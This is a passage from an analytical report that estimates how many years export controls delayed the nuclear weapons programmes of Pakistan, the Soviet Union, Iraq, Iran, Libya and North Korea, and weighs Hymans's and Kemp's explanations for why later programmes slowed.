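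Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Saunders and Pickering called reprocessing "clearly the quick, technically easier route", and American intelligence thought in 1975 that Pakistan could have a plutonium weapon by 1978 at the earliest if it had a reprocessing plant. But in March 1976 Pakistan accepted international safeguards on Chashma, so it would have had to cheat inspectors or build a copy of the plant. If it had been willing to cheat, the French cancellation may have delayed it longer than all 300 demarches did.

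The effort to close the plutonium route also had a drawback. Perkovich observes that the French plant became something of a decoy, though Pakistan hadn't planned it that way, because Washington concentrated on Paris while Khan's engineers were building Kahuta. Unlike the controlling side in Brown and colleagues' model, the United States learned which route Pakistan had taken only after Pakistan had made many of its most useful purchases.

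### What Washington did with the time

American officials saw the French decision as a way to gain time. Joseph Nye of the State Department told members of Congress in 1978 that the administration would use that time to deal with Pakistan's other nuclear efforts. In April 1979 the administration cut off aid, as US law required once a country imported enrichment equipment without full safeguards. It also considered security guarantees, a nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan, and a $290 million aid package that other officials regarded as a bribe. None of this persuaded Zia to stop. Burr (2019) reports in *Maintain Impediments* that by the middle of 1979 the administration was settling on a much narrower demand, that Pakistan should not test a bomb.

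The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December made Pakistan indispensable as a channel for aid to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed on an aid package worth billions of dollars, including F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the enrichment sanctions for five years on condition that Pakistan did not test a nuclear device.

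The demarches continued, and were frequent in the early 1980s, so the United States was trying to slow the programme while giving aid to the government that ran it. In 1982 Reagan twice sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia promised that Pakistan would not develop a weapon. Reagan then set him explicit limits, and in 1984 added a 5% ceiling on enrichment. After Pakistan exceeded it, ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, urged the White House in June 1986 to make Zia choose between aid and enrichment, according to the Wilson Center. The White House did not do so.

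From 1986 to 1989 the president certified to Congress each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which allowed the aid to continue. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President Bush declined to certify this, and the aid stopped. Perkovich thinks this came too late, because he dates Pakistan's basic capability to 1987.

Pakistan did not test a nuclear weapon until May 1998, when it responded to Indian tests within weeks. American aid may have contributed to that restraint in the 1980s, but Pakistani leaders also had their own reasons for it. Foreign Minister Agha Shahi had told the Americans in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it, not in using it. If the controls delayed Pakistan's first bomb material from about 1982 to 1984, the delay came when Washington had already decided not to force Pakistan to give up its programme.

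## Estimates for the Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea

Pakistan is unusual in having an official estimate of how many years export controls delayed its programme. No comparable figure is in general use for the Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran, Libya or North Korea. Analysts have to work from old forecasts, scientists' recollections and the dates when each country reached particular stages. Those dates are sometimes enough to estimate the delay as a range of years, though usually a wide one.

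### The Soviet Union and the uranium monopoly

The United States and Britain began trying to keep uranium from other countries before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 they formed the Combined Development Trust to buy up rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. The next year the trust persuaded the Belgian government to grant it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). For a Soviet buyer, this would have had much the same effect as a refusal to license the ore's sale.

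The trust's chairman was General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret letter of 3 December, reported that the trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes this as 97% of the world's known uranium, which is more than Groves claimed. Groves estimated that his own side had only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop ten or more years later, regardless of cost, and divided the rest between Russia and Argentina. He also wrote that complete control was impossible. He therefore knew that the monopoly would weaken if the Soviet government was willing to pay almost anything for its own ore, as it turned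 out to be.

Groves is better known for predicting that the Soviet Union would need up to 20 years to build a bomb. He made three forecasts in the autumn of 1945, each longer than the last. In September he told the War Department that it might take up to 10 years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, three years and nine months after the November forecast.

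Groves based his estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb mainly on the weakness of Soviet industry, not on the uranium monopoly, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death", and a Union Carbide executive thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy one of the American enrichment plants. Unlike most other forecasters, Groves knew about the monopoly, and this may have made him more confident. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war made more accurate estimates. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, for example, wrote in 1946 that another country would need about five years.

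The CIA's forecasts depended more directly on the uranium shortage. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) attributes the later date to the analysts' belief that the Soviets lacked good ore and could not buy the equipment they needed, because Western governments had restricted its export from April 1946.

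The analysts had evidence against this belief. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of exceptionally pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. American industry made three to five tons of calcium a year. The CIA calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but set the figure aside because it did not think they had enough ore. The analysts forecast a late bomb because they assumed the denial was working, so their forecast is not evidence that it worked.

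### What the German uranium was worth

The Soviet Union was short of uranium in 1945. In May its only atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000). That spring two Soviet physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for German stocks. They learned from company records that a firm had shipped several hundred tons. They had military counterintelligence interrogate one of the firm's managers, and were told that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the last one they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery.

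Another team found nearly 100 tons of uranium at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, put the total taken to the Soviet Union at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. In his letter later that year, Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, an amount the Soviets already had.

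Khariton later said Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project one year. According to Chernyshev (2025), a review by a scientist at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Kurchatov told Khariton that it cut the time needed to start a reactor "by several years". Both versions depend on Khariton's memory, so they are not independent evidence. Oleynikov's own estimate of several years is broader because it covers German uranium, equipment and scientists together.

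The tonnages suggest that going without captured German uranium would have delayed the Soviet programme by about one year rather than several. The first Soviet research reactor, which started in December 1946, held about 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor, which started in June 1948, needed 150. Chernyshev estimates that the German compounds could yield 150 to 200 tons of metal, roughly enough for both. Soviet mines produced only seven tons in 1945, but they expanded quickly, as did mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and according to the Nuclear Museum the supply became large enough for industrial production in 1948. Without the captured stock, the production reactor would probably have had to wait until about 1949, but a delay until the early 1950s is unlikely.

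The year saved by the captured uranium suggests that the trust would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about a year more if the Red Army had not reached the German stocks. It does not measure the delay that the trust did cause, and nobody has published an estimate of that delay.

The shortage of uranium probably delayed the first Soviet test by no more than about two years. According to Chernyshev, a Soviet plan of 1945 called for a test in 1947, and the project missed that target by about two years. Such plans tend to be optimistic, and uranium was not the only thing in short supply, so the shortage probably doesn't account for more than that. The Manhattan Project took three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has ever built its first bomb faster. The Soviet crash programme, which began in August 1945, took four years. If plentiful ore would only have let the Soviets match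 the Americans, the delay was about six months. They might have done better, since spies had given them a great deal of information about the American design and they knew for certain that a bomb would work.

A delay of zero to two years therefore seems a fair estimate, and it was more likely under one year than over. The shortage probably limited the number of Soviet bombs more than it delayed them. The Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949, according to Chernyshev's figures, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms.

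### Iraq before the Gulf War

Iraq's purchases are better documented than any other country's because inspectors investigated its nuclear programme after it lost a war. In the autumn of 1991, IAEA inspectors found a large cache of programme documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors then spent years checking Iraq's account of its purchases against its suppliers' records.

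Suppliers could have denied Iraq more than they did. Iraq began a secret programme to make highly enriched uranium in 1981. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001), a set of case studies by a former member of the inspection effort, reports that Iraq's engineers knew they could not make modern centrifuge parts accurately enough. In the late 1980s they decided to buy parts for 50 centrifuges from European companies, the tools to make more at home, and enough materials and components for a few thousand. They knew that some of these might become obsolete, but they bought sooner because they worried more that future controls would prevent them from buying later.

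Iraq used money to solve many of the remaining problems. In 1987 it gave H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, a missile contract worth 27.4 million marks. The firm's total sales three years earlier had been about one million marks. When its bank refused to finance the work, an Iraqi company lent it the money and took a half share. H&H later introduced Iraq to German centrifuge experts and agreed to supply a machine for making centrifuge parts.

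The need for secrecy delayed some of Iraq's work. In August 1987 Khidir Hamza, who then led the work on the weapon itself, took a team to Germany to buy a foundry. By his account, two companies saw through the cover story and offered to help disguise the equipment. They bid about $120 million, but senior officials in Baghdad turned the offer down because they feared that a German-built foundry would expose the site. After 1989 Iraq bought the equipment piece by piece from several countries instead. The change of plan may have delayed the foundry by two years or more. But Iraq could not use a foundry for bomb parts until it had bomb material, which it did not expect to have in quantity before the mid-1990s, so the delay may not have affected the date of the first bomb.

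The clearest case of denial came at the very end, when international sanctions stopped the delivery of a machine for making carbon-fibre centrifuge parts. A Swiss company had agreed to supply it, and a German expert was going to spend several weeks in Iraq setting it up. The sanctions followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, five months before the Gulf War began.

*Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), a brief analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank, judged that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. It also described a crash programme, begun after the invasion, to make one or two weapons from highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that was under international safeguards. It judged that Iraq could have finished no sooner than 1991. These dates are the institute's, not an official IAEA estimate. If they are right,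 controls on centrifuge technology could not have delayed Iraq's earliest possible bomb, because Iraq already had the material for it.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many years export controls delayed Iraq's longer programme, but it can be loosely compared with Pakistan's. Pakistan's enrichment project began in 1976 and had produced enough material for a bomb by about 1984 to 1986, eight to ten years later. Iraq's was on course to take about 14 years. The difference of four to six years includes every kind of difficulty, and part of it arises because Iraq's figure is the time to a small arsenal rather than to enough uranium for one bomb. Controls had also slowed Pakistan, so the comparison doesn't show how long a programme would take without them. European companies sold so much to Iraq that the controls probably account for little of the difference.

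### Iran's advanced centrifuges

Iran started with Pakistani centrifuge technology. A. Q. Khan sold it designs and parts in the late 1980s and mid-1990s, through the network he had built to supply Pakistan. According to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), Iran had acquired about 2,000 components from the network and other suppliers by 2002. Buying finished parts became harder after an exile group revealed Iran's secret sites in 2002 and governments broke up Khan's network. The United Nations added sanctions from 2006, and Iran turned to making the parts itself.

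Iran had particular trouble with two materials: maraging steel, which is extremely strong, and high-grade carbon fibre. Its first centrifuge model, the IR-1, has aluminium rotors. The later IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 depend on carbon fibre, and the IR-2m also needs maraging steel for a flexible joint. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units, which represent the effort needed to separate uranium's two isotopes. An IR-1 produces about 0.8 units a year. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, assumes four for the IR-2m and IR-4 and 6.6 for the IR-6. A country that can make only IR-1s therefore needs five to eight times as many machines to do the same work, and has to hide them in a larger building.

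There is fairly good evidence that Iran faced a shortage. In 2011 a UN panel listed "choke point" items that Iran needed for its centrifuges but could not make. Iran announced that year that it could produce carbon fibre, but its agents kept looking for high-grade fibre, and for the machines to shape it, until at least 2013.

The evidence on steel is more circumstantial. Burkhard and Albright wrote in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* (Institute for Science and International Security) that Iran had not made IR-2m centrifuges in years, which had led to speculation that maraging steel was the bottleneck. They could not tell whether Iran had since learned to make the steel or found a supplier willing to break the rules. The signs of renewed interest they cited included a 2021 Persian translation of a textbook on maraging steel.

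Voûte and Lincy do not estimate the delay in years, and neither do Burkhard and Albright. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, updated in 2019, does not either. It mentions evidence that "sanctions and other forms of pressure" had slowed the programme but does not separate the effects of sanctions from those of other pressure.

The dates on which Iran installed each centrifuge model give a rough upper limit on the delay caused by its shortage of steel and fibre. Iran tested small groups of IR-1s in February 2006 and had larger groups in its main plant at Natanz by early 2007, about a year later. It tested small groups of IR-2ms in early 2009 but did not begin installing them in the main plant until February 2013, about four years later. If the IR-2m could have moved from testing to the main plant as quickly as the IR-1, it was about three years late. But Iran had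 been working on the IR-1 since the 1990s, and the IR-2m was harder to build, so that step would probably have taken more than a year even with enough steel and fibre. The shortage may therefore have delayed Iran's second generation of centrifuges by anything from zero to three years.

After 2013 the number of machines is a poor guide to how far export controls delayed Iran, because for several years Iran had agreed to use its advanced centrifuges only for research. It had six groups of IR-2ms at its main plant in August 2013 and still had six, a total of 1,044 machines, in August 2021. By May 2025 it had about 7,060 IR-2ms, having built or taken out of storage some 6,000 more in less than four years. It also had more than 7,500 IR-4s and IR-6s. Whatever shortage had held Iran back was over, which agrees with Voûte and Lincy's judgement that trade restrictions lost much of their effect as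 Iranian industry improved.

A delay to the advanced centrifuges also differs from a delay to the bomb. Iran did most of its enrichment with thousands of IR-1s. It was still trying to buy carbon fibre in 2013, yet by that October it would have needed only two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service. Better machines would have shortened this further and made a secret plant easier to hide. But Iran's leaders had not decided to build a weapon. US intelligence believed they had halted work on one in 2003, so part of the delay since then was their own choice.

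Subtracting an old forecast from a later date can greatly overstate the delay that export controls caused. In 1995 American intelligence thought that Iran could produce a weapon by the end of the decade "if significant foreign assistance were provided", which looks like an estimate of how fast Iran could move if it could get what it needed. Iran did receive help from Khan in the mid-1990s, but its first large group of centrifuges produced no enriched uranium until April 2006. The forecast was probably too early for reasons that had little to do with controls.

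### Sabotage, the 2015 agreement and the strikes

Export controls were only one of the things that slowed Iran. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm attacked the control system for the centrifuges at Natanz. This happened during the four years Iran spent trying to get the IR-2m into service, so sabotage may account for some of the three years calculated above.

Officials have quantified the effects of the other measures by estimating how long Iran would need to make a bomb if it decided to. The first row of this table comes from the Congressional Research Service, and the others come from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

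| Measure | What Iran would be making | Time needed before | Time needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 2015 | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | 2–3 months | 1 year |
| Strikes of June 2025 | A finished bomb | 3–6 months | 9–12 months |
| War from February 2026 | A finished bomb | 9–12 months | 9–12 months |

The agreement added nine or ten months by this measure, and the strikes added about six. The rows are not directly comparable because making the uranium is only part of making a bomb. The added time counts as a delay only if Iran decides to build a weapon.

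The estimate for the strikes is also less certain than it looks. American and Israeli attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran Watch calculated after the strikes that Iran might need less than a month to make the fuel for five weapons if it could recover its uranium and some centrifuges, and several years if it could recover almost nothing. Neither figure includes the time to build a new secret plant. The 2026 war did not change the intelligence estimate, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. Reuters notes that Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists could also have set Iran back further than estimated.

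None of these months should be credited to export controls. The controls may still affect how fast Iran can rebuild, but less than they would have in 2011, because Iran can now make many of the parts itself. It also had nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges installed but idle when the strikes began, and some may be usable.

### What governments did with the time in Iran

In Iran, unlike in Pakistan, foreign governments used the time to negotiate a limit on enrichment. An interim deal took effect in January 2014. Iran either diluted its uranium enriched to nearly 20% or converted much of it into reactor fuel. The full agreement was reached in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016. Under it, Iran accepted restrictions on enrichment and gave inspectors more information, and the IAEA verified that it was complying.

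The United States then gave up much of what it had gained when it announced on 8 May 2018 that it was leaving the agreement and would restore its sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. It first used IR-2m centrifuges for production in November 2020, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60% with its IR-4s and IR-6s. By May 2025 it was running about 18,000 centrifuges and had enough enriched uranium, if enriched further, for more than two dozen weapons.

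It is hard to say how much the controls contributed to the agreement, because Iran was also under financial sanctions and may have had other reasons to accept limits. But Iran's plants still ran mainly on IR-1 centrifuges in 2013, which made the negotiators' task easier. If Iran had already had the roughly 14,600 advanced centrifuges it had in 2025, it could have made enough uranium for a bomb much faster, and an agreement would have had to remove far more equipment to keep it a year away from that.

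### Libya and North Korea

Libya received its first centrifuges from Khan's network in 1997 and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. In October 2003 Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme that December, his engineers had completed only one test group of nine machines.

Libya never reached the milestone, so its delay cannot be calculated. Had Gaddafi carried on, replacing the seized parts would have taken time, perhaps years, because the network that made them was collapsing. But he was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States when the ship was stopped, so the seizure may have hurried a decision to give up the programme that he was going to make anyway. The programme's first six years went badly even though Libya had a willing supplier, so it is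 doubtful that the last shipment would soon have led to a bomb.

North Korea bought centrifuge parts and materials abroad until 2003, then abruptly stopped. In 2010 its officials showed a visiting American scientist a large centrifuge plant that Washington had not expected, partly because there had been so few signs of imports. The arms control experts Joshua Pollack and Scott Kemp later searched North Korean patents, scientific articles, news reports and propaganda photographs for evidence of how the country had built the plant. They concluded that North Korea had largely worked out how to make the critical parts itself by 2009 at the latest, according to Quartz's 2013 report *North Korea doesn’t need China’s exports to build its nuclear weapons program*.

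Based on these dates, North Korea needed at most about six years to replace its foreign suppliers. The delay to its enrichment was probably shorter, because North Korea may have begun the work before 2003, it may have had imported parts to use in the meantime, and 2009 is the latest date the evidence allows. Pollack and Kemp also relied on what a secretive government had chosen to publish.

This shortage did not delay the first North Korean bomb. North Korea made its first weapons from plutonium and tested one in October 2006, before it had a known enrichment plant. As in Pakistan, the date of the first bomb depended only on the faster route.

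Making the parts at home also helped North Korea conceal the size of its programme. Imports leave records with suppliers, shippers and customs officers, which intelligence agencies can use to estimate how large a programme is. Pollack warned that if North Korea no longer needed imports, outsiders could neither stop its enrichment programme from expanding nor reliably detect the expansion.

### The nuclear estimates compared

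In the table, "none published" means that no figure for the effect of supply controls alone is in general use. The ranges in those rows are inferred from dates and refer to different milestones.

| Programme | Input denied | Estimated delay | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Uranium ore | None published; 0–2 years to the first test, probably under 1 | Dates in Oleynikov, Chernyshev and Gordin | Low to moderate |
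| Pakistan | Centrifuge parts and inverters | About 2 years to enrichment | Williamson | Moderate; 1–2 years is reasonable |
| Iraq | Centrifuge parts and machine tools | None published; 0–6 years to a small arsenal, probably near the low end | Dates in Albright and Washington Institute | Low |
| Iran | Maraging steel and carbon fibre | None published; 0–3 years to second-generation centrifuges, unknown for a bomb | Dates in Voûte and Lincy | Low |
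| Libya | Centrifuge parts | None published; impossible to calculate because the programme ended | Events of 2003 | None |
| North Korea | Centrifuge parts and materials | None published; 0–6 years to home-made centrifuges, zero to the first bomb | Dates in Quartz | Low for centrifuges, high for the first bomb |

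## Separating export controls from other causes of slow nuclear programmes

Estimates of how long export controls delayed individual nuclear programmes run from zero to six years. The ranges are wide mainly because other things always slowed the programmes down too. Another approach is to compare all the countries that have tried to build a bomb. Those that started after 1970 took much longer than those that started earlier. Suppliers began to coordinate their controls in the 1970s, which could explain the difference, but the timing alone does not show that the controls caused it.

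### Seventeen attempts

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counted 17 states whose leaders decided to get a bomb, leaving out those that only explored the idea. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test or, for a few states that did not test, to when they had usable weapons. For failed projects, he measured to when the state gave up. The table shows his figures in years.

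| Project begun | Succeeded | Ended without a bomb | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, Israel 15, India 10 | None | None |
| 1970–2001 | Pakistan 18, South Africa 5, North Korea 29 | Libya 33, South Korea 8, Yugoslavia 13, Brazil 12, Iraq 9, Syria 6 | Iran, 26 by 2011 |

All seven early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones did, and they needed about 17.

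The later average depends on three countries, and two of the dates are disputable. Hymans says Pakistan finished in 1990, and he dates the end of North Korea's project to 2009 because he counts its 2006 test as a failure. Using 2006 for North Korea and Perkovich's date of 1987 for Pakistan lowers the average from 17.3 years to 15.3. North Korea also froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with Washington. Leaving out those eight years lowers the average to 12.7 and reduces the extra ten years to about five.

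South Africa took five years, faster than most of the early group, but it had started building its enrichment plant before the decision that Hymans counts from.

It is clearer that later nuclear projects slowed down than by how much. Six of the ten later projects ended without a bomb, after 6 to 33 years, and an average of the successful projects leaves them out. Hymans took his list from an existing dataset, removing Argentina and adding Yugoslavia and Syria, and he warns that all such lists are unreliable. But he reports that the other available lists show the same trend.

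### Hymans's explanation: political interference

Hymans does not think that export controls caused the slowdown, chiefly because projects were already getting slower in the 1970s and 1980s. He points out in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that inspections, safeguards and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s. The IAEA and Western intelligence agencies did not know about Iraq's large programme until the end of the Gulf War.

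He also rejects lack of money and lack of experience as explanations. The states that failed had a considerably higher average income per head than the states that succeeded. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were working in a new field.

Hymans himself attributes the delays to management. He argues that scientists and engineers work well when they control their own work and believe in the project. Political leaders find it hard to interfere in states with what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational institutions, where rules and professional norms protect the civil service. In "neopatrimonial" states, one powerful man's wishes override the rules, so a leader who badly wants the bomb is likely to meddle more and get it later. Most of the early projects were in developed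 countries with legal-rational institutions, and most of the later ones were in developing countries without them.

China looks like an exception, because law did little to restrain Mao's government, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after it started and three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political loyalty. If Nie had only kept to schedule, the bomb would not have been ready before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, when the authorities sent leading scientists, including those on the nuclear submarine project, to work on pig farms.

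The Soviet Union had been helping China build the bomb but withdrew its experts in 1960, and China still finished early. A well-run project can apparently withstand the loss of a supplier, at least when that supplier has already provided a lot of help.

Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. According to Hymans, the scientists were enthusiastic at first because Israel had just bombed an Iraqi reactor, but they lost their enthusiasm after years of distrustful and domineering treatment. The interference was worst after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took charge in 1987. Hymans thinks that even the IAEA underestimated how long Iraq would have needed to make a bomb from its own material, and that the crash programme of 1990 made almost no progress. If so, the Washington Institute's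 forecast of a small arsenal by the mid-1990s was probably too early as well. Iraq's programme would then have been slower than forecast, but export controls would not be responsible for any more of the delay.

He also objects to asking when Iraq would have finished if nobody had stopped it. Imagining another ten years of undisturbed work means assuming that Saddam did not invade Kuwait, though the invasion came from his own needs and personality, and that he still had faith in his scientists. The objection applies to any long counterfactual, but less to one that assumes only that a refused shipment went through than to one that assumes a war never happened.

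McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, debated the book with Hymans, and two reviewers doubted that he had ruled out other causes. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Iraq was short of technical staff and its industry was weak. The same regime also built ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons, which is hard to explain if its style of government ruined the nuclear project. Kampani's objection matters for export controls because a country with few skilled people and little precision industry most needs to import.

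Matthew Fuhrmann, the other critic, observed that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest project in history under a neopatrimonial government. He thought the case studies could persuade readers that management matters, but could not show how much it matters compared with other causes. Hymans agreed that researchers should now try to measure this, and said that most of the rival explanations had received too little study for him to test them at length. Hymans has given good reasons to think that mismanagement accounts for much of the slowdown, but neither he nor his critics have calculated its share of the extra ten years.

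### How weak the early controls were

Governments were withholding nuclear technology long before they had a formal system for doing so, which makes the argument from timing less decisive. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* traces American efforts to keep centrifuges from other countries back to the 1950s. In 1954 a US diplomat reported that Brazil had secretly sent chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges. By the late 1970s the United States was also pressing other suppliers directly, for example over Pakistan.

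Gheorghe, who teaches international relations at Bilkent University, believes pressure from the great powers was decisive. In her theory, suppliers competing for customers will sell technology that helps a buyer build weapons unless the great powers restrain them. The United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to cooperate on this early in the Cold War, but cooperated better from the mid-1970s, after relations improved. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014.

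Gheorghe's count of states that succeeded in building a bomb drops in the mid-1970s, when the main exporters started to coordinate, and not in the 1990s. This weakens Hymans's claim that controls came too late to matter. But the count would look much the same if he were right that bad management slowed the programmes, because poorer states with weaker institutions began trying for a bomb at about the time the exporters first coordinated. The count is also a poor guide to how long the successful states took.

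Inspections may have delayed Iraq's programme even though inspectors failed to find it, because hiding a programme takes time even when it succeeds. Iraq turned down the German foundry, for example, because it feared exposure. The delay from hiding is due partly to inspections and partly to export controls, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

Only one of the 17 projects, Syria's, began after suppliers agreed on a common list of dual-use goods in 1992, and Israel bombed that project's suspected reactor in 2007. The slowdown that Hymans found is therefore mostly evidence about the uneven controls of the 1970s and 1980s, and it can't show how long the stricter post-1992 system would delay a country starting from nothing.

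### Kemp's argument: basic centrifuges became easy to make

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also doubts that controls can do much, but for a different reason. His *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly all states can now make a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The technology needed for a bomb has not changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved enormously.

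Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, an article on Kemp's findings, that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts fourteen, but these are countries that got centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The numbers need not conflict, because a small team can still have foreign help. On either count, most of the countries managed without much of what export controls are supposed to deny.

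Kemp's estimates of development time are more useful for calculating a delay. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that countries that developed their own simple centrifuges took two years on average, and that Pakistan took six to complete its eventual design. A competent country that has to develop centrifuges because it cannot buy them would therefore need about two extra years, minus the time it would have spent getting imported machines to work. It may also need time to learn to make the parts in quantity, since developing a machine is only one step towards a plant or a bomb.

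The average probably understates how long poorer countries would need. It comes from countries that succeeded, and those that developed centrifuges independently include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden. The American company Union Carbide estimated in an older study how long different countries would need to make bomb material with centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive. Its estimates were about five years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, 6.5 for an intermediate one such as Brazil and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt. Weak industry alone could therefore add three years. Union Carbide also assumed that the non-industrial country would need help from an industrial one. If so, a complete refusal to help would stop its programme. Kemp's work implies that such help is no longer essential.

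As Jenkins explains, Kemp accepts that export controls cause some delay, because they force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that come up. He also thinks they limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other ways of making bomb material, according to Nextgov. This fits what happened in Iran, which had basic centrifuges running in large numbers years before advanced ones.

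Hymans and Kemp disagree less than they seem to about whether making a bomb has become easy. Kemp told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. If he is right, one cannot simply divide the slowdown into a part due to controls and a part due to bad management.

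### How much time foreign help saved

If refusing to sell delays a programme, then selling should speed it up. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* covers transfers of the most sensitive technology, meaning enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs. Montgomery cites Kroenig's work for at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002. A 2010 Carnegie summary of a discussion with Kroenig and Albright describes governments as particularly worrying suppliers because they have resources and expertise and can undermine export controls. Fuhrmann studied civilian help and concluded that it encourages proliferation, especially when the recipient faces a security threat. But a finding that help encourages states to seek the bomb doesn't measure how many years the help saves them.

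Hymans thinks the effect of foreign help depends on who receives it. Well-run projects can use it to go much faster, while badly run ones gain far less and may even be set back. Foreign training enabled many Yugoslav scientists to leave the country, so too few remained to build a bomb when President Tito ordered one in 1974. Montgomery's statistical study of many countries supports Hymans's view.

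Fuhrmann objected that India scored about the same as Yugoslavia on the index of government capacity that Hymans used, yet had clearly benefited from foreign help. According to McAllister and colleagues, Hymans answered that India's institutions were strong and called the index very crude. He may well be right about India, but if researchers have to classify each country by judgement, knowing how its nuclear programme turned out may influence their classification.

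A. Q. Khan's network saved Libya roughly no time, though it should have been the clearest case of help saving time. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant and received blueprints for a bomb, but inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its original crates, according to Hymans. North Korea made better use of what it got, but its first bomb used plutonium, so the network did not bring that bomb forward either.

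Montgomery goes further and argues that the network slowed its customers down. The designs Khan had stolen were incomplete and inaccurate, and they were for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They also came without the designers' practical knowledge. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge to use these designs, and Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Because all the customers used the same parts, one discovery exposed several programmes. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and knowledge of the machines later helped with the sabotage in Iran.

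Pakistan took six years against an average of two, but this is weak evidence that Khan delayed it by four years, because Pakistan was building a complicated machine with little industry, while the average is for simple machines, some of them built in much richer countries. Khan's knowledge of European suppliers must also have saved his engineers a lot of searching.

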